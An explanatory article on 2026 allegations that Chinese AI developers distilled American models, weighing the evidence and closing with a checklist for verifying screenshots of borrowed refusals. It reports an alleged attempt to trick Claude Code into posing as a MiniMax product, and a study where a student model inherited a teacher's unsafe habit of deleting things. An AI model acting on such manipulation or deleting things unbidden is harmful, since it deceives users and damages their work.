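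China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the joint advisory the day after its release. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, report that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures.

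The ministry is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic accepts. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry standard and says Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open models. It also says xAI distilled from OpenAI's models, and quotes Elon Musk's answer when asked about this in court, which began "Generally AI companies distill". This makes deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers a more plausible explanation for Grok's 2023 refusal than it was at the time, although xAI may have started distilling after that.

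But the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address Anthropic's more specific allegations, which describe acts that would be wrong even if every company distilled. Anthropic says the networks that gave these companies access used stolen credit cards and login details, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' data to a foreign company without telling the customers.

The legal position is less clear than words like "theft" suggest. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract violation. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it is hard to argue that distillation takes trade secrets, because anyone with an account can see ordinary answers. It thinks the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI alleged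 in September that distillers could do this.

American companies also face complaints about their training data. In reporting Anthropic's accusation, Fortune (2026) mentioned that the company had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it isn't evidence about whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic alleges.

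### Political answers and missing safeguards

Anthropic said in February that it had observed DeepSeek using Claude to generate "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

An "alternative" to a query could be a politically acceptable answer or a harmless replacement question. DeepSeek's models may have learned to deflect political questions partly in Claude's words if Claude wrote answers, but if it only rewrote questions, the deflections came from somewhere else. Anthropic published no examples that would show which Claude wrote.

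An outsider could test whether Claude wrote the political deflections in DeepSeek's open models by comparing both those deflections and the models' refusals about weapons with Claude's writing. If only the political deflections resembled Claude's writing, that would support the idea that Claude wrote them. The comparison could also miss Claude's involvement, because DeepSeek would have told Claude what kind of text to write, and Rawat and colleagues found that unusual instructions can hide a teacher model's usual style.

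In February, Anthropic said distilled models were "unlikely to retain" American companies' safeguards, and by September it was saying flatly that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is more careful and says distillers can copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios raised a different concern in April, warning that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

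Anthropic is right about filters and account monitoring, which run on its own servers, so nobody can copy them by collecting answers. Whether a student model learns to refuse depends on the data its developer collected. Most of the campaigns targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which would yield few refusals of the familiar kind. More likely sources of Claude's refusals are the conversations Moonshot saved from its customers and the transcripts SenseTime bought from data vendors, because they came from ordinary users making their own requests.

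Anthropic also says its own research found that distilled models could gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. A student model might therefore learn how to help with a dangerous request without seeing any examples of refusals. Anthropic gives no figures for this finding.

Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an April 2026 study by Yong and colleagues, in which Kimi K2.5 refused fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic would predict this, but Moonshot may simply have chosen to train its model to refuse less. Testing which explanation is right would require a version of Kimi trained without any American model's answers.

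The same article describes an experiment by Dang and colleagues in which a student model acquired a teacher's unsafe habit of deleting things, despite keyword filtering of the training data. The student's deletion rate was 100%, against a baseline of 5%. If habits can pass through a keyword filter, a developer who removes every answer containing "I'm sorry" might still pass on some of the teacher's caution.

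### Accusations based on what models write

Earlier accusations against DeepSeek relied more on its models' outputs. Soon after it released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that the model often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues also found that V3 misidentified itself in their tests, but the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 often did so too, and none of these disputes involves Meta.

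Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers has a 60% chance of making this mistake, and a model exposed to ChatGPT's text only through the web has a 30% chance. The mistake would then double the odds of deliberate training, so an investigator who started at 50% would move to 67%. DeepSeek gave the web explanation when it published its R1 paper in Nature in 2025. It denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning and wrote that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The joint advisory contradicts this but gives no evidence that a reader can check.

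If a model never gives another company's name as its own, that is little evidence against copying. The agencies allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into responding as if it were a MiniMax product. If a developer saved answers produced this way, the answers would already contain the developer's own name.

Style comparisons don't rely on what a model calls itself. In 2025, Copyleaks, a company that sells detectors of AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed about three quarters of the writing by DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI. The classifiers could report no match if they disagreed, so the result is stronger evidence than a forced choice would be. But Copyleaks had trained them to recognise only four families of models, and R1 could have been closer to a family outside those four. Even a correct match would not show how DeepSeek obtained OpenAI's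 text.

Kimi K3 is a better subject for a new test because Moonshot releases its models openly. An outsider could use Rawat and colleagues' method, with an earlier Kimi model as the reference. However, the method did badly without the teacher's reasoning, and Claude's full reasoning is hidden. The earlier Kimi model may also have been trained on Claude's answers, which would make K3's link to Claude look weaker. Failing to find a match with Claude would therefore mean little, though a clear match would still be useful evidence.

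Anthropic could run a much stronger test, because it has the answers it sent to the accounts it suspects. For each request, it could have the same version of Claude write a second answer with the same settings and keep that answer private. It would then measure which of the two K3 finds more probable. If Moonshot never trained on the collected answers, K3 should prefer the sent answer half the time, however much it writes like Claude in general. If K3 preferred the sent answer for 52% of 10,000 independent requests, the result would be

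$$z = \frac{0.52 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000}} = 4$$

with a p-value of about 0.00003. The test would not show who collected the answers, since Moonshot could have bought them from a reseller, but the account records could help with that. Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes a test of this kind.

### Checking a screenshot of a borrowed refusal

Most readers will meet this subject through a screenshot in which one company's model refuse in another's words. These checks run from the quickest to the most demanding:

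1. **Reproduce the refusal.** Send the same request several times, if possible through the API and without a system prompt, and record the model version and date. A refusal that never recurs may have been a rare answer, a product of hidden instructions or a fake.
2. **Find out which model answered.** If the weights are public, run the request on a downloaded copy. A refusal that appears only in the company's own service may come from a safety filter or from another company's model behind the scenes.
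3. **Judge how unusual the wording is.** Give the request to several unrelated models. "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" is nearly worthless as evidence, while a reference to another company's policy deserves a closer look.
4. **Collect a few hundred refusals on different subjects.** Count how often the wording appears and where. A phrase that turns up once suggests stray text, and one that dominates every subject suggests that the developer trained on it.
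5. **Look for an innocent source.** Check the base model, public datasets and older web text. Check the dates too, because a model can't have learned from one that came out after its training ended.
6. **Compare ordinary answers.** Run a test for distillation or shared weights on text other than refusals, and include models with no known connection as controls.
7. **Look for account records and the company's reply.** Then claim no more than the evidence supports. "This model learned from text that ChatGPT wrote" is often a reasonable conclusion from outputs, but "this company stole ChatGPT" needs evidence of who collected the text and how.
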